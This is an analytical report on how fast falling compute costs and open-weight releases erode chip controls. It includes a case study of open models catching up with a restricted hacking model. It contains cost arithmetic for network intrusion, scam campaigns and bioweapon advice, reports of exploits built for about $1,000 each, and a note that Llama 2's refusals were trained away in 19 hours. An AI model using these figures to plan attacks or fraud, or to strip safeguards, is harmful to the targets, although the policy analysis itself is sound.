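| Sanctioned company | 10²⁵ | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 20 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| Small group | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 years | 5.5 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |

All of these figures are calculated from assumed inputs, and nobody has observed the delays. If X first appeared in October 2026 and its computing requirement fell tenfold a year, the firm could train it from about June 2027 and the small group from early 2031.

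The firm's wait is short because it has a fifth of the compute it needs, and even the slowest rate closes a fivefold gap in a year and a half. If the firm also added enough chips to double its compute every year, its wait would fall from 18 months to 11 at the threefold rate, and from eight months to six at the tenfold rate. The small group starts with a twenty-thousandth of the compute it needs, so its wait depends heavily on r.

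The choice of C has a modest effect on the waits in the table. If the first model with X took ten times as much compute as Grok 4, every wait would grow by a year at the tenfold rate and by about two years at the threefold rate. The real requirement could also be below C from the first day, because the first developer to reach a capability may have used far more compute than it needed, as xAI apparently did with Grok 3.

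The formula gives the date when an actor can start training, so the length of the run must be added to get the finish date. A longer run performs more operations, so it can begin earlier, but it also takes longer. If the actor does not change its methods once the run starts, it finishes earliest with a run of 1/ln(r) years, or just over five months at the tenfold rate. With a run of that length, the small group could start three months sooner than with a 90-day run, but it would finish only about three weeks sooner, about four and a half years after X first appeared.

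### A thousandfold in five years

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre (2024) projected that the dollar cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which does not affect the number of operations shown in the table above.

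Scharre's thousandfold fall in five years, or about fourfold a year, combines two rates. One is the 8.4-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, or 2.7-fold a year, and the other is a doubling of chip performance per dollar every 2.1 years, or 1.4-fold a year. Together these come to 3.7-fold a year and about 740-fold over five years, which Scharre rounds up. On this projection, a model that costs $1.5 billion to train in 2026 has an equivalent that costs $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

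The result is very sensitive to both rates. The five-year fall would be about 80-fold if both were at the slow end of the 95 per cent intervals that Scharre reports, and about 22,000-fold if both were at the fast end.

Scharre's projection belongs near the slow end of the table. With improvement of 3.7-fold a year, a small group that spent the same $52,000 on ever cheaper computing would wait about seven and a half years. His rate of improvement in methods covers only pretraining.

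He also considers an actor that export controls cut off from every improvement in chips after 2020, when Nvidia released the A100. By 2027, the same training run would cost this actor ten times as much as it would cost the leader. Scharre concludes that the actor would still reach any given capability only two to three years after the leader. The formula also gives a lag in that range, 2.3 years, if the two have equal budgets and better methods cut the computing needed for a capability 2.7-fold a year. If better methods cut it tenfold a year, the lag would be one year.

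This handicap grows because the leader's chips keep improving while the denied actor's do not. At Scharre's rates, the wait for a newly developed capability grows by four months each year. If the chip embargo holds, it should therefore delay a capability from 2030 longer than one from 2026.

In some of Scharre's examples, costs fall faster than his stated rate allows. He estimates that a model which would cost the restricted actor over $10 billion in 2026 would cost it about $50 million by 2030, through better methods alone. But his stated rate, a halving every 8.4 months, gives a 52-fold fall in four years, which would bring $10 billion down to about $190 million. The $50 million figure instead fits a fall of about 200-fold, which is the rate when hardware improvements are included, and the restricted actor supposedly doesn't get those. At the stated rate, the cost would reach $50 million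 in 2031. His conclusion about a lag of two to three years doesn't depend on these examples.

Scharre's figures depend on algorithmic improvements remaining widely available. He also assumes that a restricted actor can make up for old chips by buying more of them. But it is harder to make a larger number of slower chips work together on one model, so his figures probably understate the delay.

### Does the rate hold all the way down?

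The formula assumes that the computing requirement falls at a constant rate from C to B. This is fairly safe for the state-backed firm, since the requirement has to fall only fivefold. It is less safe for the small group, which needs a 20,000-fold fall, because the series that starts with GPT-4 shows a fall of only about 150-fold.

The amount of computing needed for a fixed capability may fall more slowly as it gets smaller. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the most valuable innovations of the past decade helped large training runs much more than small ones. For the smallest runs they considered, around 10¹⁵ operations, they could account for only about a 76-fold gain in efficiency over the period, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested. Ho and colleagues also suggest that requirements might fall faster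 at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this and assumed equal rates.

Suppose the requirement for X falls tenfold a year for two years, to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and threefold a year after that. The small group would then wait 6.8 years instead of 4.3. The state-backed firm would still wait eight months, because it would reach X before the slowdown began.

A much slower rate is conceivable. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. At that rate, the small group would wait 21 years and even the firm would wait more than three. But better data probably accounts for much of the overall gain, and the small group can download a better dataset as easily as anyone else, so the 1.6-fold rate is better read as a lower limit on r.

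In theory, a hardware limit could keep X out of reach forever. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which an actor with fixed compute can never get beyond a certain level of capability, however good the methods become. If X lies above that level, the actor can reach it only by getting more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of efficiency gains can depend on the choice of baseline. They describe a series of ever larger models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The series seems to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with the older LSTM design, because its advantage over that design grows with scale. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly gain.

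This matters for X because the first developer to reach it will already be using the best methods of the day, so only later reductions in the computing needed will bring X closer for anyone else. A rate fitted to progress since 2012 partly reflects gains from replacing designs that nobody uses any more, so it could make the wait look too short. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures have less of this problem because they compare recent models with one another, although they have other problems.

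Chip limits might also affect r. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may never discover it. Scharre suggests that a shortage of compute could have the opposite effect by pushing researchers to work harder on algorithms. Controls on China leave American laboratories free to run large experiments, so most discoveries that require them would still happen. These discoveries would shorten a Chinese firm's wait only if the firm could learn about them.

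### Methods, data and skill

In the table, every actor benefits from each improvement as soon as anyone makes it, but leading developers have become much more secretive. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but included almost no such details in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and other people having the same idea.

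If an outsider's methods need e times as much compute, the wait grows by ln(e)/ln(r) years. At the tenfold rate, the 61-fold gap between developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* would add 21 months, and the state-backed firm would wait two and a half years instead of eight months. A small group working from published papers might be that far behind, but a firm that can hire experienced researchers probably wouldn't be.

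A fixed handicap adds a fixed delay, but secrecy can also lower the rate at which an outsider improves. If leading developers cut the computing requirement tenfold a year and only a threefold improvement becomes public, the threefold column of the table applies to an actor who relies on public methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, concludes that proprietary methods could slow them substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continues to be shared across the field. Secrecy would therefore extend the time a hardware limit keeps a capability out of reach, but not indefinitely.

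The denied actor also can't spend all of its compute on one successful run. Scharre estimates that the final training run of a model like GPT-4 costs tens of millions of dollars, but that earlier runs and experiments bring the total to around $100 million. If half of an actor's compute goes to trials and failures, B is half as large and the wait is one halving time longer. An inexperienced group would probably waste more than half. It would also have to assemble its own training data, and the useful data for some hazardous capabilities may not be public.

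Other people's models can shorten the wait, even when none of them has X. A small group can download a weaker open-weight model and continue training it. If that let the group skip nine-tenths of the training, it would reach X a year earlier, assuming the compute needed for X falls tenfold a year. The group could also let its model reason for longer before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made the models much more expensive to run. A gain like that could let the group get X from a smaller training run, unless the first model with X already used the same technique.

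Secrecy and failed runs seem likely to delay the state-backed firm more than these shortcuts help it, so the eight-month estimate is probably somewhat too short for a firm that trains its own model from scratch. A wait of one to two years seems plausible, though this is a judgement. The small group's estimate of 4.3 years could be wrong by more in either direction. The wait could easily double if the computing cost falls more slowly, and published models could make the estimate irrelevant.

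### When somebody publishes the weights

The formula applies only to actors who train X themselves. An actor who can download X only has to wait until someone with far more compute publishes it.

At the tenfold rate, the state-backed firm can train X after eight months. If the run takes a month and the firm publishes the weights two months later, the small group has X eleven months after it first appeared, instead of after more than four years. The group would have waited just as long for the download if it had started with no chips instead of eight.

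How long weak actors are denied a capability therefore depends on the strongest developer willing to publish its weights. Falling costs make it more likely that such a developer exists. Scharre's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose first version cost $600,000 to train and was released with open weights. If a capability costs a billion dollars to reproduce, only a handful of companies can do it, and they might all keep it private. Thousands of organisations can afford $600,000, and weak actors gain access if any one of them publishes.

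Past delays have often been shorter than those the table shows for the small group, though they vary a good deal. Scharre counts 35 months before an open equivalent of AlphaFold appeared, 14 months for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5. These figures are for models of similar general performance, and a particular hazardous capability could take more or less time. The refusals a developer builds into its model add little to the delay. After Meta released Llama 2, an "uncensored" version took 19 hours to train and then went online for anyone to download.

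Stolen weights are as useful to whoever receives them as published ones. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. He estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once the weights have been stolen or published, a hardware limit can keep X from the small group only if it keeps the group from getting those few chips.

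## Does the cost of running a model still limit who can use it?

Cost stops very few people from running one copy of a model whose weights somebody has published or stolen. But it limits how many copies they can run at once and how long each can work on a problem.

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without repeating the work. Copies are also hard to get rid of. Barnett thinks a state that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy.

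Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B, from July 2025, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The small group in the previous section would need about 47 years to train it on its server of eight H100s, but could run the finished model on the same server straight away.

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per token for each weight it uses. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, so one token takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations and a long answer of 10,000 tokens takes 4.4 × 10¹⁴. Training the model took as much computing as producing 11 billion such answers.

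### Fitting a model into memory

A machine can run a model at a useful speed only if its fast memory holds all the weights. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 31 billion of them. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the model needs:

31 billion × 2 bytes = 62 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single chip can hold the model. Users can also round each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but shrinks it to 15.5 gigabytes. It then fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes.

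The memory left over also matters, because a model stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation. These take up more room as the text gets longer and as more conversations run at once. A model that barely fits in memory can answer short questions for one person, but it can't reason at length or serve many people at once.

The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they don't fit on one server of eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The small group would need two servers, costing $48 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier, or one if it could halve the size of the files without ruining the model. That is a real expense for an individual, though not for a criminal business.

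### From the frontier to a gaming computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent the previous December. In public votes on which of two answers is better, a small Qwen model from July 2025 ranked between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and o1.

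Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks. These tests also mostly require single answers, whereas breaking into a network takes many steps, and a small model may make a mistake at any of them.

There seems to be no newer measurement of this delay. Epoch AI found that open models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The wait may be longer for models that run on gaming cards. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 trailed the best closed models by the average four months, the total delay would be nearly two years. This is only a guess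 by someone who works with such hardware, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

An actor doesn't need to own the hardware, because many companies host open models and charge by the token. The advantage of running the model at home is that no host can see what the user asks.

### How fast running costs fall

Several groups have measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls, and their estimates differ even more than those for training. Over three years, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached certain scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last.

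Price per token can be misleading, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves and the model writes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 per cent more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its price at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation that separates the effect of time from the effect of a better score:

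log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where further gains are harder. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for the same score. The fit uses the models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model, since a sensible buyer would choose one of those.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For repairing real software, the central estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points, and the 90 per cent interval included the possibility that the price did not fall. This uncertainty matters because software repair is the closest of the three tasks to hacking.

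Prices fell fastest for the best performance. In the highest band of scores on the science questions, the price dropped about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. A new hazardous capability would belong in the highest band, so its running cost could fall steeply at first.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition, as sellers accept smaller profits. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so nobody can charge much more than the hardware costs. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they estimated that better methods cut prices around threefold a year, which is the price-based rate mentioned earlier.

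Developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. They can train a small model on far more text than is optimal for the training budget, or distil it from a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training text per active weight in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. When developers with many chips do this extra training, everyone who downloads their models needs less compute to run them. A limit on a developer's training chips could conceivably make its published models more expensive to run, although Chinese developers have published cheap ones anyway.

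The most recent data show a slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The price per token for a given capability fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Sellers hardly changed the prices of existing models, so nearly all of the fall came in steps, when they released better models at similar prices. The price for a given capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

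Zhu's index covers the whole market, but an attacker would look for the cheapest model that does the job. Among models that would have ranked in the top quarter in January 2025, the lowest price per token fell about 57 per cent a year, or by a factor of 2.3. This rate is uncertain because only seven models in the data met that standard at the start, but it is much slower than the other estimates for the cheapest models.

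Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied the token counts, had measured them only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. He withdrew a result on this question that he had reported in August. His data also cover too few of the relevant models to test Epoch AI's estimate that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. That estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, including the choice of how long the model should reason.

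The cost of a fixed task therefore seems to have fallen roughly fivefold to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The rate for 2026 is less certain. Token demand appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such a shortage could keep prices up even as methods improve.

### The best results cost more each year

Old capabilities become cheaper to run, but new ones tend to start at a higher price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They show how both trends can hold with a hypothetical example in which running a model becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They warn that access to the best performance could become concentrated among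 users with large budgets.

Running costs can delay a group that already has a model's weights if the model has a dangerous capability only when it reasons for a very long time or makes many attempts and picks the best. In a December 2024 demonstration of this kind, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to have a version of its o3 model attempt a set of visual puzzles. If costs fell fivefold to tenfold a year, a $3,000 task would cost $300 to $600 a year later and $30 to $120 the year after that.

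The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of long reasoning will become a serious burden because users pay it every time. In a similar reply in February 2026, Epoch AI accepted that users pay for each use, but doubted that the burden would last while the price of any given capability was falling so fast.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether recent progress depends on rising spending. It counted a model as able to do a task only if the model cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge, with limits ranging from 1/4 to 1/32. The length of task that models could complete within these limits still doubled about every three months. This is evidence against the idea that models are improving mainly because users pay for more computing. However, even a small fraction of a human wage can add up to a large bill for an attacker who wants the work done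 a million times.

### One success or many

The case that hardware still matters is strongest for attacks that require running a model many times. Long reasoning, repeated attempts and parallel work by thousands of agents all use computing power, so an attacker with fewer chips can do less of each. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker needs to succeed once or many times.

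*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents doing data-analysis tasks. At October 2026 list prices, the average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and $0.055 with a GLM model. These tasks are harmless and much easier than many attacks, so the prices are only a rough illustration of the arithmetic.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts and each attempt costs $8.46. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the expected number of successes is 0.01n.

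| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $254 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 300 | $2,538 | 95% | 3 |
| 3,000 | $25,380 | almost 100% | 30 |
| 30,000 | $253,800 | almost 100% | 300 |

The third column is the relevant one for an intruder who wants to get into one company's network. If a chip limit cuts him from 3,000 attempts to 300, his chance of getting in only drops from almost 100 per cent to 95 per cent. To bring it down to 26 per cent, the limit would have to remove 99 per cent of his computing. He could also make up for the limit by running fewer servers for longer, since one server running for a year does as much work as 365 servers running for a day.

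The last column matters to a swindler who contacts people one by one, because a tenfold cut in his computing means a tenth as many victims. The price of computing also determines whether the fraud is profitable. At $8.46 per person and a 1 per cent success rate, he spends $846 on computing for each victim, so he loses money if the average victim sends $500. With the cheaper model, he would spend $5.50 per victim if it were equally persuasive, and $55 if it were a tenth as persuasive. A budget of $100,000 would let him contact about 11,800 people with the expensive model or 1.8 million with the cheaper one.

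The example of the intruder leaves out that attempts with the same model are not really independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, however much computing the attacker uses. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when a program either opens a locked system or doesn't. The real price per attempt may also be much higher than $8.46, although Epoch AI reports that an open model turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

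Help with a biological weapon is closer to the intruder's case, because one success could be catastrophic, but the attacker would need even less computing, since a person can act on only so much advice. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each come to ten million tokens, which would cost $500 even at $50 per million, the highest price in *Same Context, Different Agents*. If such an attacker failed, the cause would be inadequate advice or the difficulty of the laboratory work, not a lack of chips.

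For a state, the relevant volume is much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. A state with a tenth of that memory could run roughly 3 million to 17 million frontier agents. That would be plenty for espionage against selected targets, but having only that many could still be a serious handicap if the state wanted to search all the world's important software for flaws before its rivals did, or to use AI throughout its economy.

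Cutting an actor's chips reduces the number of agents it can run in proportion to the cut, but delays its training of X only in proportion to the logarithm of the cut. Limits on volume are therefore more effective than limits on training, at least at first. But both weaken as methods improve. If better methods let a chip run three times as many copies of X each year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's chips can run as many copies after 2.1 years as the leader could at the start. The swindler can also contact three times as many people each year without buying more chips.

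## How long did the most advanced cyber capabilities stay exclusive?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on one demanding test. Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was still well behind, so how long the capability stayed exclusive depends on what counts as having the capability.

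### From restricted access to a public download

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried less about Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities than about its ability to turn them into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and combine those into complete attacks. The company therefore gave the model only to selected organisations in a group called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first. The members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

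Outside testing broadly supported Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was uniquely powerful, which Anthropic had an obvious interest in making. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model was a step up over earlier ones. One AISI test requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six out of ten attempts.

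Other American companies were not far behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although CFR cited a report that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, later tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview did better on a test of building exploits, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7.

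Those figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI put its hacking ability at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. On the exploit-building test where Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Soon after the release, SecureWorld claimed in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs, but the claim rested on one narrow test.

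Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners had access. The most likely release date for the weights is 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. They were still unavailable on 18 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives August as the month of release.

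If so, 143 days passed between Anthropic's announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. This period would be a little longer if it started when Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview, and a little shorter if it ended when Z.ai's partners got access.

### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 caught up is a comparison that Anthropic published on 29 September. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Each model gets a flawed version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

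The two models' success rates were 12.2 per cent and 13.7 per cent. If all the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least 1.5 percentage points about half the time. The attempts were probably not independent, since each model's 410 attempts work out at ten for each of the 41 vulnerabilities, and a model that can exploit a flaw once can probably do it again. Fifty successes could come from exploiting five flaws every time or from exploiting all 41 about once. The result is therefore consistent with the models being equally capable or with either one having a moderate advantage.

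On Anthropic's benchmark for exploiting compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. This shows that GLM-5.3 had improved a great deal on GLM-5.2, but not that it had matched Mythos Preview.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away, so it benefits if governments and customers think open models are dangerous. But the finding also undermines Anthropic's claim to have something nobody else has. Ahmed's (2026) headline, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, went further than these two benchmarks can support.

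In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them, according to Baptista and Chen. Nobody had independently verified those scores at the time. Z.ai also had reasons to promote the model, which it had presented as an alternative to Anthropic's restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too.

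The ability to find flaws is also hard to score. GLM-5.3 got 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. But when the CyberGym study used models to look for new ones, they caused 759 crashes, and manual checking confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, as noze points out. An attacker using a model that scores well on such a benchmark may still have to sort through many crashes to find a new vulnerability.

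The security research company Irregular tested longer attacks, which require a model to get into protected services and move between machines. GLM-5.3 completed three out of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, and another closed model completed 12 out of 12. The tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but different scenarios alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

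Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes remembered code rather than analysing it. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source software, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Such recall could inflate scores on any benchmark built from published flaws. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, and a model released in August has had more opportunity to learn about them than one announced in April. Nobody seems to have shown that recall affected Anthropic's comparison, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to tests on current software.

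### Six Firefox releases

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI ran such a test in the autumn. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a vulnerability before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix in the meantime to learn what was wrong. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and told it to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer.

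GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, but otherwise tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker.

Epoch AI sells no models, so it has less at stake than Anthropic or Z.ai. Despite the low figure it reports, Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but probably not all, since much of the money went on research. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so later attacks may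 be harder.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them, about as much as they spent on Firefox in total. The $1,000 for a Firefox version isn't a fair comparison because it leaves out the preparation. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better open model might succeed.

The failure does show the limits of the ExploitBench result. GLM-5.3 could exploit V8 when given an old version with a known flaw, but couldn't break into the complete, current browser. Anthropic had already obtained a Chrome exploit from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, by giving it public information about two known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. So an attacker with GLM-5.3 can threaten people who haven't updated their software, and sometimes people who have,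 but can't count on breaking into every target.

Mythos Preview may also have an advantage when source code is secret. Anthropic showed that the model could identify Windows vulnerabilities from Microsoft's updates, which requires reconstructing readable code from compiled programs. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models could do the same.

### Four months or seven?

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. It might therefore welcome evidence of an American lead, but its estimate of that lead is shorter than Epoch AI's.

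| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, 70 narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
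| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Best open models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index, from January 2026 | Best open models | 4 months on average |

The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or analysing a program without its source code. A technically trained beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

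On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble carrying out a long plan. AISI regards this result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because there were fewer simulated networks. The networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's.

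AISI also found the open models cheaper to use. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

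AISI's estimate of the lag may be slightly too long, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The models' safeguards hardly affected the results. AISI sells no models, but it relies on closed developers for early access to their systems.

Epoch AI's cyber index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. In October, GLM-5.3 was the top open model on the index. The best closed models had reached its score six to seven months before August, in January or February 2026, about when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. CAISI's estimate of four months gives April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The two estimates seem to differ mainly on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April models.

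A small difference in measured ability could produce that disagreement. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. After the best closed models make a jump that large, an open model that falls just short of the new level may have its lag measured from the previous generation. A slightly better open model would match the new level, and its measured lag would be at least two months shorter.

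The jump also gives some reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. At their pace of improvement before April, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November, so a full match in August would put an open model ahead of that trend. That could have happened, particularly if Z.ai concentrated on hacking, but the cyber index suggests that it didn't happen.

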